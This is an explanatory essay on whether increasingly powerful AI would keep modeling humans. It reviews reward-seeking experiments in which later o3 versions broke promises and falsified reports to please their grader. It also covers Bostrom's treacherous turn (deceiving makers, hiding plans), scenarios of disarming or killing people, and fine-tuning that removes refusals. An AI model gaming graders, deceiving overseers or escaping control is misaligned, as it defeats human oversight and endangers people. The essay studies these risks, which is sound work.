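Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. They examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training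 run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A model trying to please its grader usually does the same thing as a model trying to help its user. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. Telling the models this in a prompt would have been simpler, but they might have disbelieved it or recognized that they were being tested.

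The researchers measured the difference between the two copies. If the first uses double quotes in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. If both follow the users, the gap is negative. The researchers repeated this with two other coding style choices and with other rivals to the grader, including OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In all, they trained 36 altered copies of each of the four versions and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

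On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against every rival. When the documents set two rivals against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing the documents, because that should have widened all the gaps. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

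The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
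| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could therefore be very honest or very dishonest, depending mainly on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also studied a different model, gpt-oss-120b, that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one matter of style, this model's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The evidence that reward-seeking grows over ordinary training still comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

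This somewhat resembles Fiske's employee and her boss. The grader set the scores, not users or company leaders, and the model increasingly did what the grader scored highly. But the grader is a program, so modeling it more closely doesn't mean modeling humans more. The model might even model humans less if it works out the scoring rule instead of what the user meant.

The experiment also measured whose preference the model acted on, not how well it understood each party. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that behaving honestly would make the grader's tests fail, and it made the promise and broke it. In another, it recalled which quotation marks the grader preferred but not which ones leadership preferred, which looks more like neglect than deliberate disregard. We can't tell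 from two selected examples which is more common.

The model seems to have followed what had produced its scores during training. Control over outcomes doesn't quite explain the pattern, because OpenAI's leaders have more power over a model than any grader does. They can replace the grader or retire the model. If the model had followed whoever had the most control, it should have favored the leaders over the grader.

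The documents changed what the model believed the grader wanted, but not whether the grader could still reward it, so no one tested what happens when the grader loses its power. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model which pleases graders only to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that aim. This is very close to the argument about people, but they predicted it rather than observed it.

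### Which of Fiske's reasons could apply to an AI?

Fiske said that powerful people need not pay attention to their subordinates, often cannot, and sometimes may not want to. The first reason applies most easily to AI. It requires only that a system adjust its effort to how much that effort achieves, and training that rewards the system for succeeding with fewer resources would tend to teach it this.

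The overload explanation applies less well to AI. A boss has one brain and many employees, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model, each dealing with a different person. Each copy still has limited time and can handle only so much text at once, but with more hardware, whether a person gets attention usually depends on whether it is worth the computing power. Overbeck and Park's experiments suggest that something similar is true of people, since the judges paid less attention to the attorneys only when they had other work of their own to care about.

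A network that predicts text or solves equations has no obvious counterpart to a desire for dominance, but it could acquire one through imitation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a theory it calls the persona selection model, in which a language model learns during its first stage of training to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. Human writing includes many rulers who despise their subjects, so a model could presumably play one. It also includes conscientious rulers, and we can't predict from the theory alone which kind a powerful AI would resemble.

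### Is this just a human failing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that we should not expect an AI to share the human weakness for power. He thought humans might have evolved to seek power in the sincere belief that they would use it better than the current rulers, and then to use it for themselves. They need not plan this, since ancestors who behaved this way would have left more descendants. He called the tendency "a specific biological adaptation, supported by specific cognitive circuits", and compared a Friendly AI (his term for one designed to have good aims) spontaneously developing it to a machine starting to bleed red blood.

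This is a good objection to the loose analogy that power corrupts people and so must corrupt machines. It is weaker for systems that learn from human text, since they could pick up human habits without having evolved as humans did. Yudkowsky was also writing about an AI whose designers had succeeded in giving it good aims, which cannot be assumed of powerful AI in general.

But a cost-benefit version of the argument doesn't require corruption. Suppose a program schedules deliveries and uses part of its computing time to predict when customers will be home. If the company installs lockers that accept parcels at any hour, those predictions no longer improve the schedule, and an efficient program will stop making them, even though it has no evolved appetite for power and no contempt for its customers. Similarly, Fiske's employee would have less reason to study her boss if he stopped deciding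 her pay, and paying him less attention wouldn't mean she had been corrupted.

Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to expect an AI to neglect people, but another remains. The remaining reason predicts less than the corruption story does, because it concerns only how much effort the AI puts into modeling people.

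## When would modeling humans stop being worth the cost?

Once a delivery company has parcel lockers, it has no use for a forecast of who will be home, because the driver leaves the parcel in a locker either way. Decision theorists measure how useful a piece of information is by its value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. If nothing the agent could learn would change its choice, the value is zero.

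### What a forecast of the town is worth

Suppose the AI that cools its data centers with water from a town's reservoir is choosing between two plans for the summer. Plan A is to pump heavily from the reservoir. This yields 100, in whatever units measure success at the AI's goals, unless the town resists by suing or closing a valve, which has a 0.3 chance of happening. If the town resists, the AI loses L and ends up with 100 − L. Plan B is to pipe in water from a lake farther away, which yields 80 for certain.

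Without a forecast, Plan A yields 100 − 0.3L on average, so the AI prefers it to Plan B as long as L is below about 66.7. With a perfect forecast, the AI can choose Plan A if the town will put up with the pumping, and the better of the two plans if it won't. When L is more than 20, the better plan in the second case is Plan B, and the average result is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94.

| Loss if the town resists (L) | Average result without a forecast | Average result with a perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
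|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 (Plan B) | 94 | 14 |
| 50 | 85 (Plan A) | 94 | 9 |
| 36.7 | 89 (Plan A) | 94 | 5 |
| 20 | 94 (Plan A) | 94 | 0 |
| 10 | 97 (Plan A) | 97 | 0 |

When L is 100, an AI without a forecast chooses Plan B and misses an extra 20 in seven summers out of ten. When L is 50, it would choose Plan A without a forecast, and a forecast is useful because it lets the AI switch to Plan B in the summers when the town would resist. When L is 20 or less, Plan A does at least as well as Plan B even if the town resists, so even knowing which resident would close which valve on what day would give the AI no reason to switch.

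For values of L between 20 and 66.7, the forecast is worth 0.3 × (L − 20). If it costs 5 to make, the AI should stop making it once L falls below about 36.7. If it costs 0.01, the AI should stop just above 20. This gives some support to the objection that a superintelligence would have so much computing power that modeling people would cost it almost nothing. In this example, a very low cost delays the point at which the AI stops until the town has lost nearly all its power to change the AI's plans. The AI still stops eventually, because the forecast is worth nothing when L is below 20.

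Power might also reduce the chance of resistance instead of the damage from it. Suppose L stays at 100, but residents become so sure of losing that the chance they resist falls to 0.01. A perfect forecast is then worth only 0.8. If making it used resources worth 5, the AI would stop forecasting, although the town could do as much harm as ever and would resist without warning about once in a hundred summers. More efficient computation helps more in this case, since the AI would keep forecasting if each forecast used resources worth only 0.01.

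The example is much simpler than any real case because it has one decision, perfect forecasts, and no later use for what the AI learns. Forecasting errors would make the AI stop modeling the town sooner. A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever way the town is going to act, is worth 4.4 instead of 9 when L is 50, and nothing once L falls below about 31.7. Repeated decisions would give the AI reason to continue longer. If one study of the town could guide a hundred such summers, its cost of 5 would come to 0.05 a summer, and the study would be worth making until L was close to 20. What the AI learns might also help it with other towns, or with this one if the town regains some power.

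The example also assumes that the AI already knows L. A real system would need some knowledge of people to estimate how much damage they could do, and it would have to keep checking, since a town that is harmless this year may hire better lawyers or buy its own AI next year. It might therefore make sense for the AI to keep monitoring residents' capabilities long after it stopped predicting their behavior. L also counts only the AI's own losses, so the result would be different for an AI that gave weight to the residents' losses too.

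### When it pays to reason about minds

An AI can often predict what people will do without modeling their minds. For example, it could forecast a town's August water use from last August's figures instead of working out what residents want and what they believe about the reservoir.

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) compares these approaches in a simulated board game. Three players try to cross a five-by-five board of colored tiles to reach their goals, and each step uses up a chip of the matching color. Two of them simultaneously offer to swap chips with the third, who accepts the offer that suits her better or rejects both. The simplest bidders learn only from how she has responded to past offers. More sophisticated bidders take the other players' perspectives to model what they want. Others also model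 what a rival thinks about them.

Each score is an average over 5,000 runs, each with 1,000 practice games followed by one scored game. When the board, chips and goals never changed, a simple bidder facing another simple bidder gained 14.8 points from negotiating, while a bidder that considered the others' goals gained 16.8. When all three changed from game to game, the simple bidder gained nothing, because it had almost certainly never seen the board before, while the one that considered the others' goals gained 22.0. A second and third layer of reasoning brought further gains against rivals that also thought about minds, but a fourth brought none.

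Gurney cites these simulations to show that such reasoning can hurt in simple settings. In the game itself, it helped a little even in those settings. But the scores don't subtract anything for computation, and a bidder that used 3 points' worth of computation to gain 2 points would have done better without the reasoning.

The benefit doesn't rise evenly with depth, either. In an earlier game where two players took turns making offers, *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) found that the first layer of reasoning about the other player helped little, but the second helped a lot because it let agents work out how to communicate their own interests.

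If a town's water use is the same every August, the AI could predict it about as well from meter readings as from any understanding of the residents.

Gurney's causal model is meant to give a machine a rule for deciding when to reason about another party's mind. Three conditions favor doing so: the two parties know different things, the machine can't find a solution by analysis, and it judges the other party to be much more or less sophisticated than itself. The machine weights each condition and starts reasoning if the total passes a threshold. It then decides whether to trust the result. It stops when it reaches the limit of its ability, or when another round of reasoning would take more effort than the expected improvement is worth.

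That last condition is the same comparison as in the water example. Greater power affects the conditions for starting in different ways. A more capable AI can solve more problems by analysis, which reduces its need to think about minds, but it will still know things that people don't, and the mismatch in sophistication will grow. Gurney included the mismatch to catch agents that misjudge their opponents, but it would also prompt an AI to model people when it correctly believed itself far superior to them. In this model, then, an AI wouldn't stop modeling people just because it was superior, though it could stop because of the effort involved. Gurney has not yet set the weights or run simulations, and the model covers only a single interaction between two agents, so it can't predict when that would happen.

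### Dependence, rivalry and irrelevance

Predicting people probably wouldn't become steadily less useful to an AI as it gained power. While the AI depends on people for electricity, chips, repairs and permission, it benefits from predicting them, but they also have reason to make themselves predictable, which they do by publishing agendas and signing contracts.

A period of rivalry might follow, in which the AI can do without much of what people provide, but people can still resist it, bargain with it or build a competing system, and so have reason to hide their plans. De Weerd and colleagues point out that reasoning about minds is more useful in competitive games, where players gain from being unpredictable, than in cooperative games, where they gain from being predictable. So modeling people may be worth more to an AI that is starting to escape human control than it was when the AI needed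 them for everything. Similarly, in the psychology experiments, people whose hold on power was insecure were quicker to notice anger in others.

The theory of conflict gives the AI another reason to watch people closely at this stage. Mohseni (2026) explains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a party gaining power can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger. The weaker party may therefore prefer to act while it still can.

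The best-known account of an AI in this position is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While the AI is weak, it behaves cooperatively, and more so as it gets smarter. Its makers test it in a closed environment, are satisfied with its behavior and release it. Once it is strong enough, it starts to pursue its own goals without warning.

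Bostrom imagines an AI that expects to be replaced by a system with similar goals. It might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it draw a false lesson and trust the next system more. To plan this, the AI would need an excellent model of its makers, because it would have to predict what particular experts will wrongly conclude from particular evidence. This is a harder version of the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether a child can predict how someone with a false belief will act.

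Another of his examples shows how the modeling could then stop. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by behaving in ways he likes, such as giving helpful answers, making money and having a delightful personality. Later it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centers of his brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. The AI needs to know what the sponsor enjoys, what he would object to and what he suspects until the electrodes are in place, after which it needs only some knowledge of anatomy. This thought experiment assumes an AI that has a fixed goal and plans around its makers, but it closely fits the argument about lapsing effort.

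*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes one threshold past which an agent can take what it wants by force, and another past which it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. An AI might pass the second well before the first. It would then have less reason to worry about what its operators thought of it, but still a good reason to learn what they would accept in trade.

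People don't necessarily benefit when a rival finds them worth modeling. When L is 100 in the water example, a perfect forecast raises the AI's average result from 80 to 94. If the AI instead took away the town's ability to resist, it would get 100 and wouldn't need a new forecast next summer. So disarming the town is better unless the effort it takes lowers the AI's result by at least 6 more than the effort of forecasting would. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares makes a more extreme argument, that an AI would find it much easier to take people apart for materials than to build a monitoring system that could catch every attempt to create a competing superintelligence by people doing their best to evade it.

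People become irrelevant when neither their help nor their resistance could change what the AI chooses. Mohseni argues that people have leverage over an AI through what they supply to it and what they can make it lose, and assumes that both kinds of leverage fade as it becomes more capable. The threat of loss fades even if people remain as capable as before. Losing one data center to sabotage would be a serious setback for an AI with ten of them but trivial for an AI with a million.

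In a reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by something like one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He also warned that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. If people matter that little to the AI's plans, forecasts of what they will do can't be worth much to it either. But even a very slight reason to model people could be enough, because an AI that used a billionth of its computing power to do so might still model them in more detail than any government does now.

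### Would people still have anything to sell?

The usual argument that people will keep their jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI could make either ten kilograms of zinc or a machine design worth $1,000, while a person could make one kilogram of zinc. Each kilogram the AI makes costs it $100 in lost designs, so it would gain by buying zinc from people at any price below that, even though it makes zinc ten times as fast. Thompson uses the same reasoning to explain why even an AI that took zinc by force might leave the mining to people.

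This works only while the AI's computing is scarce. Mohseni reports that the economics writer Noah Smith bases his case for well-paid human jobs on the limited amount of AI in the world, but that Smith grants it could be profitable to starve people and build more AI if energy can go into making more computing. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more hopefully that people are poor substitutes for AIs, so they can specialize and trade with them and needn't be replaced as horses were. But its author agreed with a commenter that such work might not pay enough to eat, as happened to Britain's horses.

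Trade also assumes that the stronger side has to pay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this point about superintelligence, and one of its commenters adds that even if people could produce more than a superintelligence from the same amount of sunlight, the superintelligence could probably force them to do so. The difference between wages and forced labor is enormous for the people involved, but it matters less to whether the AI would keep modeling them, because an overseer also has to predict when workers will slack off or rebel.

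Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do a great deal for us, and that we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or get them to see that we would pay. She is answering a comparison people sometimes use to dismiss the idea of trade between humans and a superintelligence. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, and that ants would have a bigger advantage over human cleaners inside pipes or on the outsides of skyscrapers. Unlike us with ants, an AI could talk to the humans it wanted to trade with. Even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take fewer of the AI's resources than removing them.

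Grace accepts that AI will probably do everything people can do at some point, but sees no reason why that should happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful. Her argument therefore extends the period in which modeling humans is useful, but doesn't make it permanent. It also suggests that an AI might need little understanding of people to make a deal with them. An offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you" takes some grasp of what people want, but far less than a good assistant has.

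Mohseni's model specifies more exactly when exchange with an uncaring AI could leave people better off than they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of all resources to match their old standard of living. Suppose also that a fifth is enough to keep them working. A deal can then benefit both sides only if the AI, working alone, would be less than 80 percent as productive as it is with human help. Above that level, the AI does better with all the resources and no people than with four-fifths of the resources and human help.

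Even when such a deal exists, people may not get it. A patient AI that is good at bargaining could push them toward the minimum that keeps them working. In Mohseni's illustrative path, people fall below their old standard of living while the AI still needs them. So there could be a period when the AI studied people closely even though its existence had already made them worse off.

Competition among AIs can raise the price of what people supply but, as Mohseni points out, it doesn't create the demand, so it wouldn't help people with nothing to sell. Thompson considers an AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to what people own. Such an AI has little reason to steal, but its activities might do great damage as a side effect, and Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to limit the damage. The bribe would have to be something the AI wanted, which is hard to find if the AI really is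 self-sufficient.

### Unknown uses, and curiosity

An AI might also keep people because it could find a use for them later. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez imagines bee intellectuals in 10,000 BC who notice that humans are about to reshape the environment and warn that this could be catastrophic for bees. The risk is real, but they overestimate it because they don't understand pollination, which gives humans who do understand it good reason to keep bees alive and flourishing. An AI might similarly discover that people do something it can't easily replace, and even the possibility of discovering this might persuade it to leave them alone.

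Unlike labor or trade, this reason gives the AI something to gain from studying people even when it knows of no use for them. It might even study them harder just after becoming dominant, when it had more time. But the search becomes less valuable as it goes on, since every year without a discovery makes a hidden use less likely. Bees are also a favorable example. Brennan-Marquez notes that humans ignore most plankton and have unintentionally harmed many rainforest species. Before humans studied bees, no one could have known whether bees would fare better than these species.

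Curiosity might give an AI a more durable reason to study people. Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that a superintelligence that wanted to maximize its knowledge would have to preserve humanity, because people are data that no model can replace. He appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a given set of data. A human life may have no description much shorter than the life itself. He also argues that the only way to learn how some processes turn out is to let them run. In billiards, predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravitational pull of a person standing beside the table. He adds that if an AI could simulate people in enough detail, the simulated people might be conscious, in which case switching them off would amount to killing them.

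A commenter objected that the same argument implies an AI devoted to learning would turn people into computers for calculating pi, since the only way to learn more digits is to keep computing them. Dekan replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. Pi is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program can print any number of its digits. But by the same measure, a recording of radio static is more complex than almost anything else, because random data has no shorter description, and a curious AI would presumably not value it.

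Dekan is probably right that no model could capture people completely, but an AI that predicts them for some purpose needs to model only what bears on its choices. If the town can't affect the AI's plans, studying the town's unpredictable behavior wouldn't help the AI carry them out. If an AI valued knowledge for its own sake, whether it kept modeling people would depend on which knowledge it valued.

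Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments of this kind in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website. They point out that chess programs win without wanting to, and suggest that a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world without anything like human curiosity. If it did find some minds fascinating, it could probably build others that it found more fascinating than ours.

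Yudkowsky and Soares develop the general point in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, using the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make a lot of wheels, but such an AI could get far more symmetry by rearranging the same atoms into other things. Even if its taste in symmetry favored humans, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive, or breed more symmetrical people, and store them using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs did much the same with chickens. Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument applies equally to an AI that values truth or beauty.

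An egg producer has good reason to track feed, light and laying rates, and much less reason to find out what else a hen might want. An AI that still kept people for one purpose might likewise model them very accurately in the ways that served that purpose, and hardly at all in others.

The argument about substitutes assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the AI always prefers more of the best thing to variety. An AI that had already built a million minds to its own taste might learn more from one it hadn't designed. That seems most plausible if it wants evidence about minds elsewhere. Another commenter on Dekan's post suggests that an AI might want to predict AIs it could meet in space, along with the civilizations that made them, and would need real humans to check its simulations against. Humanity would be the one confirmed example of a species that built an AI, and no mind the AI designed could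 replace it as evidence. The commenter adds that the AI would no longer need humans once it had calibrated its simulations.

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in the end only usefulness or affection could keep people around. Some horses survived the arrival of cars because they still had work to do, and others because their owners loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence, so human survival would depend on whether it cared about people.

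An AI that wanted only information about people could store it without keeping anyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it preserving human brains in amber or recording the arrangement of our atoms in a file. In the survival story they find most plausible, distant aliens might one day buy a copy of the record and run the people in it for their own purposes.

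## Does the ability to model humans fade with further training?

An AI that no longer needed to predict people could stop doing so without losing the ability. A neural network's skills don't fade without practice as a person's do, because they are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay the same however long the network goes without a particular kind of question. If a company saved them to a disk and loaded them ten years later, the network would assign the same probabilities to the same text.

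The strongest form of the reply that a learned ability persists is that an old model can be saved and loaded again, as researchers do when they compare it with a new one. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. In the water example, a forecast of the town had to be worth the resources it used every summer, but storing the network that makes the forecasts uses almost none.

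So disuse alone can't remove the ability to model humans. Someone would have to delete every copy of the network, train it further in a way that damages the ability, or replace it with a successor. Further training is the most likely of these to damage the ability by accident, because developers already do it with every assistant.

### How new training interferes with old abilities

Training a network on a new task changes its weights to lower the penalty on that task. Its old tasks use many of the same weights, and the new penalty doesn't rise when the old answers get worse. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it in a tiny model with 2 million weights, trained to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, then add modulo 1000 (keeping only the last three digits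 of the sum). As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

But a model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge needed for the right one. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented people so they could control exactly what the model had a chance to learn. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last round of training, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

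The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. This retraining couldn't have taught it the answers to the test questions, but it got nearly all of them right. Even when they did this at the end of the training on new people, the model got 96 percent right. It had kept the facts but stopped giving them as answers. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They saw something similar in a real chat model, Llama 2. Training it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut the share of harmful requests it resisted from 100 percent to zero, and training it on ten refusals brought the share back to about 99 percent.

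In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a fact can become inaccessible without disappearing. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new biographies whose answers overlapped with B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

In a simplified network that behaves the same way, training on the new facts first shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, and the network then favors the new kind of answer to every question. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another. The shift reverses once the network has learned the new facts individually, because by then the shift is interfering with them too. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from a full language model trained on the biographies,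 the collapse disappeared.

The slow decline also happens because learning each new fact shifts the model's recall of particular old facts a little, in different directions, and these small errors add up. No single correction undoes them, so this part of the forgetting is real.

How much a model really forgets depends partly on how full its network is. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, which nearly filled it, and it could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model with spare capacity could learn Spanish while losing little of its English, as long as its training also penalized changes to its existing behavior.

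Developers can add such a penalty by mixing old material into the new training, a method called replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing a model's original training data with new text generated by the unmodified model. Marek and colleagues found that the generated text can be enough on its own. They froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled text from the copy, and trained the new version to make the same predictions as the copy on that text. This eliminated forgetting in the arithmetic experiment and almost eliminated it when a small Llama model learned a language for designing computer chips.

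An AI that wanted to keep understanding people could therefore use replay to protect that ability while it learned other things. But replay takes computation, and it mainly protects what the samples cover. An AI that expected never to need people again might leave out the samples about them.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Much of a powerful agent's later training may be reinforcement learning, in which the network tries things and the training program makes its successful attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the network instead learns to reproduce answers it is given. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on math, science questions and software tool use, then compared versions that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning hardly affected the model's scores on unrelated tests,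 while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

The explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In a toy version of the experiment, a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, "4" and "8" are both correct. Supervised training might accept only "8", an answer the network would hardly ever have given. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct answers the network already tends to give, so it changes the network less.

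The KL divergence between the old and new networks on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71 percent in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the smallest possible change, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the amount of change seems to matter more than the training method.

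Later work is less reassuring. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier studies had used tasks that were too old or too similar. They used reinforcement learning to train models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and the models did forget earlier tasks. They argue that divergence on a new task predicts forgetting well only when the old tasks resemble the new one. An AI might therefore behave almost as before on tasks about pumps but quite differently on tasks about people, and this change would go unnoticed unless someone tested it on tasks about people.

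*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. When a Qwen model was trained to answer science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly. Reinforcement learning seems to disrupt a network less, though a long series of unrelated tasks could still do a lot of damage.

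### Post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people

Most of these studies tested models on facts, math or general knowledge. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models predict human behavior. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed E if a string of letters was an English word and R if it wasn't. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and then mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane".

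A model reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible response. Its score is the negative log-likelihood of the participant's actual response, the same penalty that networks train on, so lower is better. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, that corresponds to a probability of about 21 percent for the actual response.

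Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions. The post-trained models did worse in almost every comparison. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

Post-training made the models consistently worse at predicting people, but the effects were small. If the penalties followed bell curves, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random penalty from the reasoning model was larger than a random one from its base model about 54 percent of the time.

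The gap between instruction-following models and their base models has grown, however. In the Qwen family, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved with each generation. This suggests that developers' post-training methods are moving assistants further from ordinary human behavior. New assistants may still predict people at least as well as old ones did, because each gap is measured against a better base model.

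One reason the ability can fade is that people often want answers from an assistant that they wouldn't give themselves. Suppose 70 percent of people would answer a question briefly and 30 percent thoroughly, and training triples the weight of the thorough answers because raters prefer them. The model is then trained to answer thoroughly 56 percent of the time, which may make it a better assistant but makes it a worse model of those people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found this effect even when people had written every response in the training data. Favoring the less popular answers, or giving extra weight to answers at random, also made the models worse at predicting new human responses.

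### Is the ability gone, or only hidden?

A post-trained model might understand people as well as its base model does but make overconfident predictions. Suppose 60 percent of people accept an offer. A base model that gives "accept" a probability of 60 percent has an average penalty of 0.97 bits, while an overconfident model that gives it 95 percent averages 1.77 bits. Both predict "accept", so both are right 60 percent of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's top prediction was right in experiments with a fixed set of choices. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

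The "seaplane" response suggests another possibility, that a model trained to give correct answers may expect the participant to press E because "seaplane" is a word. Young children make a similar mistake in the Sally-Anne task. The model might still be able to predict the human error if someone clearly asked it to.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller with a known record. The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. The researchers also varied the prompt in two kinds of game. Base models kept their advantage when the prompt told both models to predict what a human would do, predicting better in 105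 comparisons and worse in 3, compared with 101 and 5 under the standard wording.

So a simple request isn't enough to restore the base model's accuracy. But Shapira and colleagues scored the probabilities that each model gave to the next word, such as "accept" or "reject", without letting the model reason about the person first. This makes a hidden ability harder to detect.

But post-trained models did better in simpler settings, winning by about four to one in single-round games and about two to one in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions toward how people ought to behave, which works until people start to retaliate or return favors. In *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human responses, instruction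 tuning similarly helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt on questions where they differ. A model that had lost its general ability to predict people should have done worse in all these settings.

Training on human behavior can improve a model's predictions of it. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Centaur predicted people better on tasks outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28. That is about twice the usual loss from post-training, but with a standard error of 0.10, the true gain could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 0.5.

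Centaur shows that further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people, and that the effect depends partly on what the training rewards. It doesn't show that an ordinary assistant still has its base model's ability, because Centaur started as a base model and its training data came from tens of thousands of participants, which is enough to teach a model something new.

Yuan and colleagues came closer to testing for a hidden ability by trying to make assistants more human-like again. Persona prompts changed the model's average style but restored less of the variety found among different people's answers to the same question. Training on human responses restored more of both, even on subjects outside the training data. These results would be expected if much of the ability had survived, but they come from written answers rather than choices in experiments.

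Math provides a more dramatic example of an ability that a model has but doesn't normally use. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its score on a set of math problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, without any change to its weights. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent, and much of that training's effect was to make this opening more likely. If reinforcement learning often works this way, it may leave most of a model's other abilities intact. However, there may not be an equally simple cue for predicting people.

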